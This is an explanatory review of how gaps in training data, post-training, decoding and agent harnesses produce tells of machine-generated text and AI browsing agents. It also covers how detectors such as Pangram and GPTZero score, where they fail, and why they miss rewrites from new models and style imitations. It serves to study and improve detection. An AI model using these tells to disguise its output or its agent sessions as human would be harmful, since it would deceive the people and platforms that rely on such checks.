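# Behaviours missing from training data as signs of machine-generated text, speech and online activity

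## How models imitate people and how detectors separate them

People hesitate, misspell words, swear, abandon sentences halfway and move a mouse in uneven curves. AI systems do many of these things less often, and some hardly at all. An observable difference like this is a tell if it makes a machine source more or less likely. Some tells come from gaps in the data a model learned from, while others come from later training or from ordinary software around the model.

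Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, built a website that logs clicks, key presses and pointer movements, and had 56 students and seven AI browsing agents use it. A browsing agent is a program in which a language model operates a web browser on someone's behalf. The site's flight-booking form had text fields, date pickers, drop-down menus and toggles, and all seven agents completed it. The students' pointers left continuous trails across the page, whereas the browser logged only a single movement event for each agent click, at the spot of the click. By default, Anthropic's agent, Claude for Chrome, filled in each field's text all at once instead of typing it.

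The lack of mouse movement in some agents' browsing sessions probably comes from the software that controls the browser, not from the absence of pointer trails in the web text used to train the models. Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, traced the missing movement in their recordings to Playwright, a widely used browser-control program that clicks without producing the stream of raw pointer events a physical mouse produces. Their detector still caught every agent session when they replayed real human cursor paths through Playwright. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, logged pointer movement and about 40 to 70 key presses per session from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI agents that work from screenshots. Two open-source agents that act on page elements through Playwright submitted their text with almost no key presses.

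A behaviour can drop out at any of several points between a person's act and a model's output, so its absence alone is not enough to identify the cause.

### Four stages of loss

Take an invented example. Someone on the phone says: "Um, I was gonna, no, hang on, I'll send the bloody form tomorrow."

Training data contains only what somebody recorded. Transcribers often leave out the "um" and the breath before it, though a transcript might still read, "I was going to, no, hang on, I'll send the bloody form tomorrow." If the speaker had typed that sentence, they would have deleted the false start before anyone else read it. Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026) point out in *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* that people write by creating, revising and deleting, but that usually only the resulting string of characters is recorded.

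In pretraining, the first training stage, a model learns to predict a very large body of recorded material one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training lowers the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. That average is smallest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the data, so even a perfect learner reproduces the record's omissions. If speakers swear in 2 of every 100 sentences and editors cut half of the swearwords, the best possible model of the record swears in 1 of 100. When a behaviour is underrepresented, meaning that people do it more often than the data shows, the result is underproduction, meaning that the model does it less often than people do in the same setting. Real models are worse than the best possible one,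 and they have the fewest examples to learn from in the long tail, the many words, constructions or acts that are individually rare but common taken together.

**Post-training.** Pretraining produces a base model, which continues any text in the manner of its data. Developers then train it further on instructions, demonstrations and ratings to produce an instruction-tuned model, such as a chat assistant. Raters are unlikely to reward a swearword in a message to an office, so an assistant asked to tell the office when a form is coming will probably write "I'll send the form tomorrow," even if the pretraining data contained plenty of swearing.

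Decoding is the rule by which software draws output from the model's predicted probabilities. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-Specific Fine-Tuning for Detecting AI-Generated Text* (Gromadzki, Wróblewska and Kaliska, 2026) describes the usual settings. Temperature controls how random the draw is, top-p keeps only the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to more than *p*, and top-k keeps only the *k* most probable tokens. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most probable token, so if the model gives "bloody" a 1% chance before "form", the word never appears there. Cutting off unlikely tokens with top-p or top-k can have the same effect.

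An agent also has a harness, the software that shows the agent its surroundings and carries out the actions it chooses. The harness determines what a website can observe. Wang and colleagues found in the source code of Skyvern, an open-source agent, that when a text is longer than 20 characters, the software enters all but the last 20 at once, then types those 20 at intervals of 10 milliseconds. For the 28-character sentence "I'll send the form tomorrow.", a website would receive "I'll sen" all at once and then "d the form tomorrow." key by key, in a rhythm no human typist produces.

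Training on recordings of real speech might bring back the "um", but more training text would not change how Skyvern's code fills in a field.

### From score to verdict

A detector takes a text, a recording or a browsing session and returns a score, often between 0 and 1, with higher scores for more machine-like cases. It classifies cases that score at or above a threshold as machine-generated. Suppose a detector scores 100 human texts and 100 machine texts as follows. The counts are invented, and the last two columns give the error rates for a threshold at the lower end of each band.

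| Score | Human texts | Machine texts | False positive rate | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8–1.0 | 1 | 60 | 1% | 60% |
| 0.6–0.8 | 4 | 25 | 5% | 85% |
| 0.4–0.6 | 5 | 5 | 10% | 90% |
| 0.2–0.4 | 20 | 7 | 30% | 97% |
| 0.0–0.2 | 70 | 3 | 100% | 100% |

With the threshold at 0.6, the detector flags 1 + 4 = 5 of the 100 human texts. Its false positive rate, the share of human texts it wrongly flags, is therefore 5%. It also flags 60 + 25 = 85 of the 100 machine texts, so its true positive rate is 85% and it misses 15%. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 makes the false positive rate and the miss rate equal at 10%. This shared value is called the equal error rate, and it is lower for better detectors.

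The AUC measures a detector's performance without setting a threshold. It is the probability that a random machine text scores higher than a random human one, so guessing gives 0.5. The 100 machine texts and 100 human texts in the table form 10,000 pairs. Counting pairs from the same band as half correct, the detector ranks 9,522.5 of them correctly, which gives an AUC of about 0.95. Despite this high AUC, the detector misses 40 of the 100 machine texts if a school or journal requires a false positive rate of 1%.

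Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, suggest that users first set the highest error rate they can accept and then compare detectors under that cap. Of the tools they tested, only Pangram, a commercial detector, kept false positives at or below 0.5% without losing accuracy. The University of Chicago's BFI research brief on the same work, also titled *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), reports that open-source detectors misclassified up to 78% of human text as AI.

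Counting in-between verdicts as AI can change the rates as much as moving the threshold does. In the study *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), GPTZero, another commercial detector, had a very low false positive rate when only clean "AI" verdicts counted, but the rate rose tenfold when "mixed" and less confident verdicts counted too. None of these measures accounts for how rare machine cases are in real traffic, which also affects how many flags are correct.

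### What text detectors measure, and how well they do

Many text detectors are classifiers trained on texts labelled as human or machine-written. They learn to separate the two using either countable features, such as sentence length and punctuation, or the text itself.

Other detectors measure how predictable a text is to a language model. The simplest, a baseline in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), averages the log probability that a model gives each token and treats a high average as a sign of machine-generated text. Researchers often express the same quantity as perplexity, the exponential of the negated average. Eight tokens with a probability of 1/4 each have a perplexity of 4. If one of the eight has a probability of 1/1000 instead, as a stray "bloody" might in an office email, perplexity doubles to about 8. DetectGPT (2023)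 makes small changes to a text and checks how its probability changes, since text generated by a model tends to be near a local maximum of that probability. These detectors respond fairly directly to a missing long tail, because rare words and unusual phrasings make a text hard to predict.

Detectors trained on labelled examples do better than perplexity-based ones on familiar material. *Detecting the Machine* (Baidya, Baidya and Chawla, 2026) compared both approaches on answers by ChatGPT and by Mistral-7B, a small open model. Classifiers built on pretrained language models reached an AUC of at least 0.994 when the test texts came from the same source as the training texts, against about 0.91 for detectors based on perplexity. No detector held up across both new subject areas and new models. It can be hard to know which approach a commercial product uses. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for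 Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* describes GPTZero as a neural classifier trained end to end, while the research organisation Epoch AI describes it as relying on perplexity and how much it varies across a text.

The best detectors of 2026 are very good at identifying text written entirely by a model. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, tested detectors on more than 36,000 documents. Pangram 4.1 caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts, and so did Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose Google model that the researchers asked for its judgement. Of 9,687 human texts in English, Pangram flagged none and Gemini one. General-purpose models have only recently become good at this task. On a smaller sample, GPT-4o, from 2024, judged authorship of the wording with 55% accuracy, while Claude Fable 5.2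 reached 94%.

Detectors miss more machine text when a model is asked to imitate a particular person. Epoch AI gave three models five passages by a known author and asked for a new piece in the same style. Pangram, GPTZero and a third detector, Originality.ai, missed between 10% and 18% of these imitations, and about a quarter or more of those in scientific writing. They missed at most 2 of 297 passages generated with a plain prompt. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the 495 human passages. For ordinary English prose, a flag from the best detectors is therefore strong evidence that a machine wrote the text, but a pass is much weaker evidence that a person did.

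### When the data changes

Three lines of research bear on this subject. Web bot detection was developed around scripts and scrapers, and it uses mouse movement, typing rhythm and browser properties to distinguish humans from bots. AI-text detection is older than ChatGPT. Geng and Poibeau (2025), in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text*, trace it to tools such as GLTR and Grover, both from 2019. The study of distribution shift covers how models and detectors perform on data unlike their training data. Such a shift occurs when a speech recogniser trained on tidy transcripts has to process a caller saying "no, hang on". It also occurred for bot detectors when agents arrived. Choudhary and colleagues tested four human-or-bot classifiers on agent sessions, and three of them each classified between 30% and 39% of the sessions as human.

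Text detectors face the shift when new models are released. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 model versions from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT. They trained detectors on the rewrites and set each threshold to flag 1% of human abstracts. Detectors trained on rewrites by the version under test caught nearly all of that version's rewrites. Detectors trained only on the same company's earlier versions caught more than 85% for 18 of 20 new versions, but only 26.6% for GPT-5 and 3.8% for Meta's Muse-Glimmer. For the Meta version just before Muse-Glimmer, the detection rate was above 99%.

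These two versions also differed most in vocabulary from their predecessors. Detectors can also miss text from models older than the ones they were trained on. Those trained on the three latest OpenAI versions caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites. Running all 23 detectors together catches nearly all the rewrites but also flags about one in eight human abstracts.

Pangram also missed rewrites. Version 3.3.2 flagged only 1 of 5,000 human abstracts, but the share of rewrites it missed ranged from 6.5% for GPT-5 to 79.8% for Muse-Glimmer. This is consistent with the 97% that Desai and colleagues report, because they tested a later version of Pangram on texts that were not rewritten from human originals. The missed rewrites do suggest that a tell can soon stop working, because a detector may have learned the patterns of particular models and little about machine-generated text in general.

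Behavioural detectors can also fail on tasks they were not trained on. Wang and colleagues' classifier could tell their agents and students apart almost perfectly by typing, scrolling and mouse use. When they trained it on shopping and forum visits and tested it on flight booking, its F1 score fell from 0.999 to 0.630. F1 combines the share of cases found with the share of labels that are right.

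### Where "machine-generated" stops

If the caller had dictated the sentence and let an assistant tidy it up, "I'll send the form tomorrow" would express a person's intention in a model's words. Whether it counts as machine-generated depends on the definition, and Geng and Poibeau found no agreed one. Some authors include any text that a machine has produced, modified or extended, even if it only corrected a comma, while others include only text that a model generates itself.

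People who write with a model mix its text closely with their own. Dycke and colleagues recorded 99 people writing with and without a model's help and kept 362 texts, about three quarters of them co-written. On average, 51% of the tokens came from the model, and authorship switched between person and model about 23 times in a text of about 460 words. Labelling a whole document AI-written requires choosing a minimum share of AI tokens, which published datasets often don't state.

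The choice greatly affects the results. With the minimum at one half and any "mixed" verdict counted as AI, Pangram reached an F1 score of 0.93 on these texts, but it flagged 16% of those that were mostly human, far above its false positive rate on purely human writing. When the researchers instead asked which sentences broke a rule that allowed AI only for polishing, the score dropped to 0.25. The finished wording doesn't reliably show what the writer had asked the model to do.

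Desai and colleagues separate who had the ideas from who wrote the prose. That helps, but the boundary of "AI prose" is still arbitrary. Their benchmarks count any human text that has passed through a model as AI prose, and the lightest edits in one benchmark change a median of only 2% of the words. Pangram applies its "AI-assisted" label only above a certain amount of editing, so the researchers did not score it on such texts. Translation is also a borderline case. According to *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026), Pangram's documentation puts AI translations outside the detector's scope, even though a model chose every word.

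## When a gap in training data becomes a sign of a machine

For one behaviour in one setting, such as swearing in messages between colleagues, let *h* be the share of messages in which people swear, *d* the share in comparable messages in the training data, and *m* the share when a model writes the messages. Underrepresentation means that *d* is smaller than *h*, and underproduction means that *m* is smaller than *h*. All three shares must come from the same setting because a model predicts each token from the text before it. If a corpus contains many patents, which rarely include swearing, they should hardly affect how a model continues an office chat as long as the corpus also has plenty of office chats.

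### Three kinds of gap

Some behaviour is never recorded. If someone writes an angry reply but deletes it before sending, no web crawler will collect the reply or the decision not to send it. People also leave out what they consider obvious. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) calls this reporting bias and traces it to the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, roughly that speakers should give as much information as the listener needs and no more. Reporting bias also makes unusual events overrepresented in text. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) notes that news text mentions plane crashes far more than motorcycle crashes, though motorcycle crashes may be more common.

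Other behaviour is recorded, but only in a few examples. Sometimes this is because most occasions go unrecorded. For example, there is far more edited text than word-for-word transcripts with every "um". Other times it is because people seldom do it, in which case *d* may equal *h* and the behaviour isn't strictly underrepresented. It still matters here because a model may learn it badly from so few examples.

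Developers also remove recorded behaviour from training data. The clearest case is C4, a large corpus of web text whose makers dropped every document containing any word on a blocklist. According to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), the list was first compiled to keep "bad" words out of a search engine's suggestions. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) found only 47 mentions in the filtered corpus of offensive words that don't refer to a minority. A trained classifier still judged 5.75% of the documents toxic, compared with 0.01% by word list, so the filter removed offensive words more thoroughly than offensive attitudes. C4 was the only corpus in that analysis with an explicit keyword filter, so its near-total lack of swearwords isn't typical. Post-training can also remove a behaviour after the model has learned it.

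Swearing can fall under all three headings because they classify the reasons a behaviour is missing from training data. Nobody records a curse muttered at a screen, a regional swearword may appear only a few times in a corpus, and filters delete the common ones. Breathing also fits these headings fairly easily, since text contains no breaths and audio recordings do unless an editor cuts them out.

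Missing training data is a weaker explanation for why models don't stay silent or forget as people do, since both differences could exist even if the data were perfect. A person who doesn't answer a message leaves no text, but a chat assistant answers every message mainly because its software runs the model each time one arrives. Data on unanswered messages wouldn't change that unless the developers also gave the model a way to stay silent. Similarly, someone who forgets a client's name will usually look it up before writing, so the slip goes unrecorded. But a model may avoid the slip simply because the name is still in the text it is processing.

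### The argument from gap to tell

To get from a gap in the data to a usable tell takes four premises:

1. People show the behaviour at a measurable rate in the setting concerned.
2. The training data shows it less often.
3. The model therefore underproduces it.
4. The shortfall survives decoding and the harness, and an observer can see it.

The unsent reply probably satisfies the second premise but fails at least one other. The recipient of a message can't tell how many drafts came before it, so they can't observe the behaviour or compare it with a human rate. A mail provider that logs drafts would be better able to do both.

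Decoding or the harness can also produce a sign of a machine when the training data has no gap. For example, decoding at temperature zero removed the swearword, and the browsing agents left no mouse trails because of their harness.

The third premise causes most of the difficulty, because it is easy to confuse a behaviour that is underrepresented in the training data with one that is merely rare. Rarity alone gives no reason to expect a difference between a model and people, since the best possible base model matches the frequencies in its data. If people swear in 2% of messages and the data shows 2%, the model also swears in 2%.

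Where the data does underrepresent a behaviour, the same reasoning predicts that the model will produce too little of it. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this by training small models on a constant amount of C4 plus text from 4chan, an anonymous forum with a great deal of abusive language. They raised the 4chan share from 0% to 25% in steps of five points, and the base models' output became more toxic as the share rose. Toxicity isn't the same as swearing, but the result is good evidence that the amount of such language in the data affects how much of it a base model produces.

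Language models can sometimes overcome a gap in their training data. Text seldom mentions the usual colour of things, and small language models tend to get such colours wrong. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) tested much larger models, including GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* and concluded that very large text-only models can overcome some kinds of reporting bias. They tested whether a model could name a colour when asked, which is easier than showing a human habit unprompted.

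### Do models lose what is rare?

Real models are not the best possible ones, so they might still produce a behaviour less often than it occurs in the data. This is hard to check because nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, avoided this problem by using an artificial language. They trained a GPT-2 network on 1.5 million web sentences and treated its output as the language, so that they could compute the exact probability of every sentence. They then trained new models on a million sentences from the artificial language and tested them on 500,000 others.

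The new models underestimated the probability of genuine sentences, especially rarer ones. After about five passes through the data, one model estimated the probabilities of its training sentences almost exactly but still underestimated those of the test sentences. When models got a fresh batch of data in every round, up to 30 million sentences, the error shrank and then levelled off.

This is the most direct support for the third premise, though the models were small by current standards. The evidence also concerns individual sentences. A model could underestimate the probability of thousands of particular sentences containing swearwords and still swear at the right rate overall, if it assigned the lost probability to other sentences containing swearwords.

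The absence of something from a model's training data also doesn't mean the model can't produce it. In *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) searched the RedPajama corpus, 1.3 trillion tokens of training text, for every short sequence in several sets of questions. In NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, 21.1% of the four-token sequences and 44.4% of the five-token sequences never occur in the corpus. (A token can be a whole word or part of one.) The missing sequences aren't always obscure; one is "asked king to send him". In CoQA, a set of questions about given passages, 9.4% of the four-token sequences are missing. Models therefore often have to process sequences that were not in their training data.

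*Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (Merrill, Elazar and Smith, 2024) measured how much of the text a model writes is absent from its training data. The study had Pythia-12B, an open base model, generate 500 documents, then searched the model's entire training corpus for the token sequences in them. In the generated text, 93% of ten-token sequences were absent from the corpus, compared with 98% in human text written after the corpus was complete. Token pairs were absent slightly more often in the model's text than in human text, at 8% against 5%. Much of what the model copied was software licences and boilerplate code. Larger models copied more than smaller ones.

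*AI as Humanity's Salieri* (2024) found a similar pattern with a different measure, which scores how hard it is to rebuild a text from web snippets. Texts by professional writers and historical figures scored 66.2% higher on average than texts by language models. So models do write things they have never seen, but somewhat less than people do.

Misra and Mahowald (2024) ran a cleaner experiment on grammar in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*. English allows "a beautiful five days" as well as the usual "five beautiful days". They found 2,448 examples of the rarer construction in a corpus of 100 million words, or about 0.02% of its utterances. They trained small models with and without these examples, replacing the deleted text with repeats of other sentences. A model passed a test item if it rated the correct phrase above four faulty versions, and guessing would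 pass 6.25% of items. Models trained with the construction passed 70% of the items, compared with 47% for models trained without it.

The models had apparently learned the unseen construction from related phrases such as "a few days is all we need", because removing those as well made the construction less likely. A model may rate a phrase as correct without using it as often as people do. But the experiment does show that we can't assume a model hasn't learned a construction just because it is missing from the training data.

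### Facts and patterns

The evidence on rare facts is much less favourable to models. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a quiz question and its answer. The accuracy of BLOOM-176B, a large open model, rose from 25% for questions with about 10 such documents to above 55% for those with 10,000. People who could consult the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the rare questions, so those questions weren't simply harder. Kandpal and colleagues also deleted the relevant documents for a sample of questions and trained a second model without them. This model did significantly worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents.

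*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) attributes part of this to how training adjusts a model's weights. Each fact affects the weights in proportion to how often it appears in the training data, so a rare fact has only a small effect, which later adjustments for common material often overwrite.

Accuracy also has a statistical limit that better training cannot remove. If a corpus states many people's birthdays and 20% of these facts appear exactly once, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to the Good–Turing estimate, which uses the share of observations seen only once to estimate the chance that the next observation will be new. Many birthdays that appear only once imply many others that never appear, and a model cannot infer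 the missing ones from the rest. The limit doesn't apply to everything rare. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which developed the argument earlier, finds no statistical reason for models to err on systematic facts, which follow rules.

That difference matters a lot for tells. Swearing when annoyed and apologising for a late reply are patterns, and a model can learn them from many different examples. The name of a small-town bakery is arbitrary, as is the meaning of a rare word. *LongTail-Swap* (Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues, 2025) found that small models were much worse at telling correct from incorrect uses of rare words than of frequent ones. In models trained on 10 million words, the gap was about 32 percentage points on a test of meaning but only 13 on a test of grammatical agreement. Training on 100 million words improved results even for words that the models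 had seen equally often.

Newer models have stored far more rare facts but don't always recall them. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and tested whether models could complete each one when given the text that originally preceded it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3, both from 2025, could do so for 95–98% of the facts, but they failed on 25–33% when asked direct questions without first writing out their reasoning. The gap between popular and rare facts was a few percentage points for storage and often more than 25 points for recall. With reasoning, the models recalled 40–65% of the facts that they had stored but could not recall directly.

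The third premise therefore holds reasonably well where the training data underrepresents a behaviour in the setting concerned. Where a behaviour is merely rare, the premise holds for arbitrary details but is doubtful for general habits. Even arbitrary details may be hard to use as signs of a machine, because a model that invents a birthday states birthdays as often as people do, and only a reader who knows the correct date will notice the error.

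### How much an absence proves

Suppose people swear in 2% of messages and a machine in 0.1%. A person is then 0.02/0.001 = 20 times as likely as the machine to write a message with a swearword. A clean message is very weak evidence, because the machine is only 0.999/0.98 ≈ 1.02 times as likely as a person to write one. But if messages are independent, these ratios multiply, so 240 clean messages give a likelihood ratio of (0.999/0.98)²⁴⁰ ≈ 100 in favour of the machine.

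The table shows how this changes with a few swearwords or with some dependence between messages. The messages are independent unless otherwise noted in the first column.

| What 240 messages contain | Chance if a person wrote them | Chance if the machine did | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No swearing | 0.8% | 79% | 100 to 1 for the machine |
| Swearing in exactly one message | 3.8% | 19% | 5 to 1 for the machine |
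| Swearing in exactly two messages | 9.4% | 2.3% | 4 to 1 for a person |
| No swearing, in 12 conversations of 20 messages that each contain swearing throughout or not at all | 78% | 99% | 1.3 to 1 for the machine |
| No swearing, if one person in five swears in 10% of messages and the others never do | 80% | 79% | about even |

Grouping messages into conversations cuts the number of independent observations from 240 to 12. Real conversations aren't so uniform, so the true figure would lie in between. Differences between people weaken the evidence even more. In the last row, people still swear in 2% of messages on average, but four out of five would send 240 clean messages without trying, so the absence of swearing is useless as evidence. It would be stronger evidence if the same person's earlier messages contained swearing at a steady rate and the observer had them for comparison.

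The odds that a machine wrote the messages are the odds before seeing them multiplied by one of these ratios, so the ratio alone is not the probability of a machine author. If there are 1,000 human accounts for every machine account, a ratio of 100 to 1 gives odds of 1 to 10 that a machine wrote the messages.

The machine's exact rate of swearing matters little when swearing is absent. If the machine never swore at all, the 100 to 1 would rise only to about 128 to 1. The rate matters much more when there is a single swearword, because a machine rate of 0.01% instead of 0.1% would turn 20 to 1 into 200 to 1. Such small rates are hard to measure. If a behaviour is much rarer than 1 in *n*, then *n* samples will nearly always contain none, as *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out, and the result cannot separate one tiny rate from another. *Rare Event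 Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) adds that post-training makes unwanted output improbable but not impossible, so behaviour that never appeared in testing can appear once millions of people use a model. Anyone running the machine can also ask it to swear.

### Where the missing probability goes

The probabilities of all possible messages add up to 1, both for people and for a model. If the model gives too little probability to messages with swearwords, it must give too much to others. In the example, the share of messages with swearwords is 1.9 percentage points lower for the machine than for people, so its share of other messages is 1.9 points higher.

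Suppose people show some behaviour in 1.9% of their messages, and a model always writes something else instead. If these replacements are spread over thousands of ordinary wordings, nobody will notice them. But if they are all one stock phrase that people use in 0.1% of messages, the model will use it in 2%. The phrase is then 20 times as likely to appear in a message from the model as in one from a person. It would take about 156 independent messages without the missing behaviour to provide equally strong evidence. This is a good reason to look for what a model does too much, even when studying what it does too little.

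In the artificial-language experiment, LeBrun and colleagues found that the missing probability hadn't gone to the most common sentences. They then made up to 30 edits to each test sentence, swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing tokens. The model overestimated the probability of these damaged sentences, which means it was producing too many rare sentences of this kind.

Chat models' best-known excesses, by contrast, are ordinary words used too often. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (Juzek and Ward, 2024) identified 21 words, including "delve" and "intricate", that ChatGPT used significantly more than human authors did and whose use in biomedical abstracts jumped between 2020 and 2024 for no obvious reason. These words appear in well-formed sentences, and a reader can spot them without knowing which human habits they have displaced.

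### Testing for the cause

To find out which stage produces a tell, researchers need to change that stage, hold the others fixed and see whether the tell changes. Li and colleagues did this for pretraining data by adding 4chan text to a constant amount of C4. Misra and Mahowald deleted one construction and kept the number of tokens the same. Researchers can't always hold everything else fixed. Kandpal and colleagues deleted documents that made up about 30% of C4, so their second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, and they compared the two models only on questions whose documents had been deleted.

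Decoding is the easiest stage to test because the model can stay the same. When Merrill and colleagues lowered Pythia-12B's temperature, a decoding setting, to 0.5, the share of new ten-token sequences fell from 93% to 71%. At least on this measure, that 22-point drop is far larger than the five-point difference between the model's ordinary output and human text.

Post-training is harder because it consists of several steps. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) used Olmo 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each step. The developers trained two of its versions, Think and Instruct, both first on demonstrations, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally with reinforcement learning. For each prompt, Karouzos and colleagues generated 16 answers and measured how much they differed in meaning.

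| Version | Change at demonstrations | Change at answer pairs | Change at reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |

The changes are percentages of the base model's diversity. Think's demonstrations came from only two other models, while Instruct's came from a wider range of sources, which suggests that the choice of examples affects where diversity disappears. Versions of Olmo 3 that skipped the first two steps and went straight to reinforcement learning kept 93%. When Karouzos and colleagues stopped the Think models from writing out their reasoning before they answered, diversity didn't come back, so the answer format wasn't the cause.

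Even this comparison is imperfect, because the two versions differ in starting point as well as in data. Instruct's training started from the Think model after Think's demonstration step. A step's effect also depends on how much diversity earlier steps have left. Answer pairs may have had little effect on Think because little diversity remained.

The type of training that narrows a model's output most can also differ between larger and smaller models in the same family. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured how widely the earlier OLMo 2 models spread their probability over possible continuations of a story. In the model with 7 billion parameters, training on demonstrations reduced this spread by 42.3% and training on answer pairs reduced it by 20.5%. In the model with 13 billion parameters, the reductions were 14.9% for demonstrations and 25.6% for answer pairs.

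For closed models, outsiders have to rely on indirect evidence. Juzek and Ward found that the 21 words they studied were far rarer in scientific abstracts, news text and Wikipedia than in ChatGPT's writing, which makes pretraining data an unlikely source of the excess. They couldn't examine ChatGPT's base model, so they compared the base and chat versions of Meta's Llama 2 instead. ChatGPT's abstracts were clearly more predictable than human ones to the chat version, but not to the base version. This points to post-training, as does the finding in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) that a later Llama model uses almost all the reported words more after instruction tuning. But the two Llama 2 versions differ in both fine-tuning and training on human ratings, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

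## Rare words and constructions lost during text generation

A model that has learned exactly how often people use a word or construction can still produce it too rarely, because decoding software often changes the model's probabilities before it draws a token. Suppose that after "I'll send the form", people write "tomorrow" 50% of the time, "today" 30%, "later" 12%, "tonight" 5% and "pronto" 3%, and that a model has learned these rates perfectly. Top-p sampling with *p* set to 0.9 keeps the most probable words, in order, until their probabilities total at least 0.9. The first two words total 0.80 and "later" brings the total to 0.92, so the software keeps those three and discards "tonight" and "pronto". It then divides the remaining probabilities by 0.92 so that they add up to 1.

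Lowering the temperature has a milder effect, making unlikely words rarer without removing them. The software raises each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescales the results.

| Next word | People, and the model before decoding | Top-p at 0.9 | Temperature 0.7, no cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| tomorrow | 50% | 54.3% | 60.0% |
| today | 30% | 32.6% | 28.9% |
| later | 12% | 13.0% | 7.8% |
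| tonight | 5% | 0% | 2.2% |
| pronto | 3% | 0% | 1.1% |

People choose "tonight" or "pronto" 8% of the time, but under top-p sampling the machine never produces either. In a text of 200 independent choices like this one, a person would pick a discarded word about 16 times on average. The chance of picking none is 0.92²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 17 million. After only nine such choices, a person would more likely than not have picked at least one.

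In real text the evidence builds up much more slowly. At many positions the model gives one token almost all the probability, so there is little to discard, and top-p at 0.9 removes at most 10% of the probability at each step. A word that the software discards in one place may be the most likely choice in another. An observer needs the probabilities at each position to detect the shortfall, and usually has to estimate them with a different model.

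Decoding rules that differ only slightly can still produce different texts. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Truncation Samplers Are Nested*, had a small open model answer 200 maths problems under two rules that discard slightly different sets of tokens. They linked the random draws so that both runs produced the same text until a draw landed on a token that only one rule kept. The two texts diverged within 256 tokens for 73% of the problems and within 1,024 tokens for 93.5%. Across eight pairs of rules, accuracy barely differed, so a benchmark that checks only answers would reveal little of the change in wording.

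### Why software discards unlikely words

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) introduced top-p, which they called nucleus sampling, in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* to reduce repetition and incoherence in generated text. They had GPT-2 Large continue 5,000 web passages under different decoding rules. Always choosing the most probable token left 74% of the continuations stuck in a repeating loop. Sampling from the full distribution avoided the loops but produced incoherent text with slightly too many rare words and a perplexity of 22.7, compared with 12.4 for human text. They attributed this to an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of unlikely tokens that together received too much probability. Top-p at 0.95 lowered perplexity to 13.1, close to the human figure, whereas keeping only the 40 most likely tokens lowered it to 6.9.

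Cutting off the tail of low-probability tokens removes good but unusual words as well as mistakes. In *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) proved that discarding tokens below some probability threshold can guarantee that every remaining token could really occur at that point, but this does not guarantee that all the discarded tokens were mistakes.

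GLTR, a tool that colours each word by its rank in a model's predictions, made the overuse of likely words easy to see. Words in the top 10 are green, the rest of the top 100 yellow, the rest of the top 1,000 red and all others purple. Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush (2019), who introduced the tool in *GLTR*, found that human text used words outside the top 100 about 2.4 times as often as generated text. Their GPT-2 samples came from low-temperature or top-40 decoding, so this gap reflects the decoding rule as well as the model. In a test, 35 students told real from generated text with 54% accuracy without the colours and 72% with them. The students always did the uncoloured round first and had a short tutorial between rounds, so practice may explain some of the gain.

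Trained classifiers and detectors that measure how surprising a text is have since replaced GLTR. *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida, 2025) tested 37 decoding configurations and found that detector accuracy is highly sensitive to decoding.

Top-p is still in use, alongside about a dozen other rules. Khanbayov and Kurban found that nearly all of them keep only the top-ranked tokens and differ in where they set the cutoff. Min-p, one of the better-known successors, keeps tokens whose probability is at least a fixed fraction of the most likely token's. Its reported advantage disappeared when a later study tuned every rule equally.

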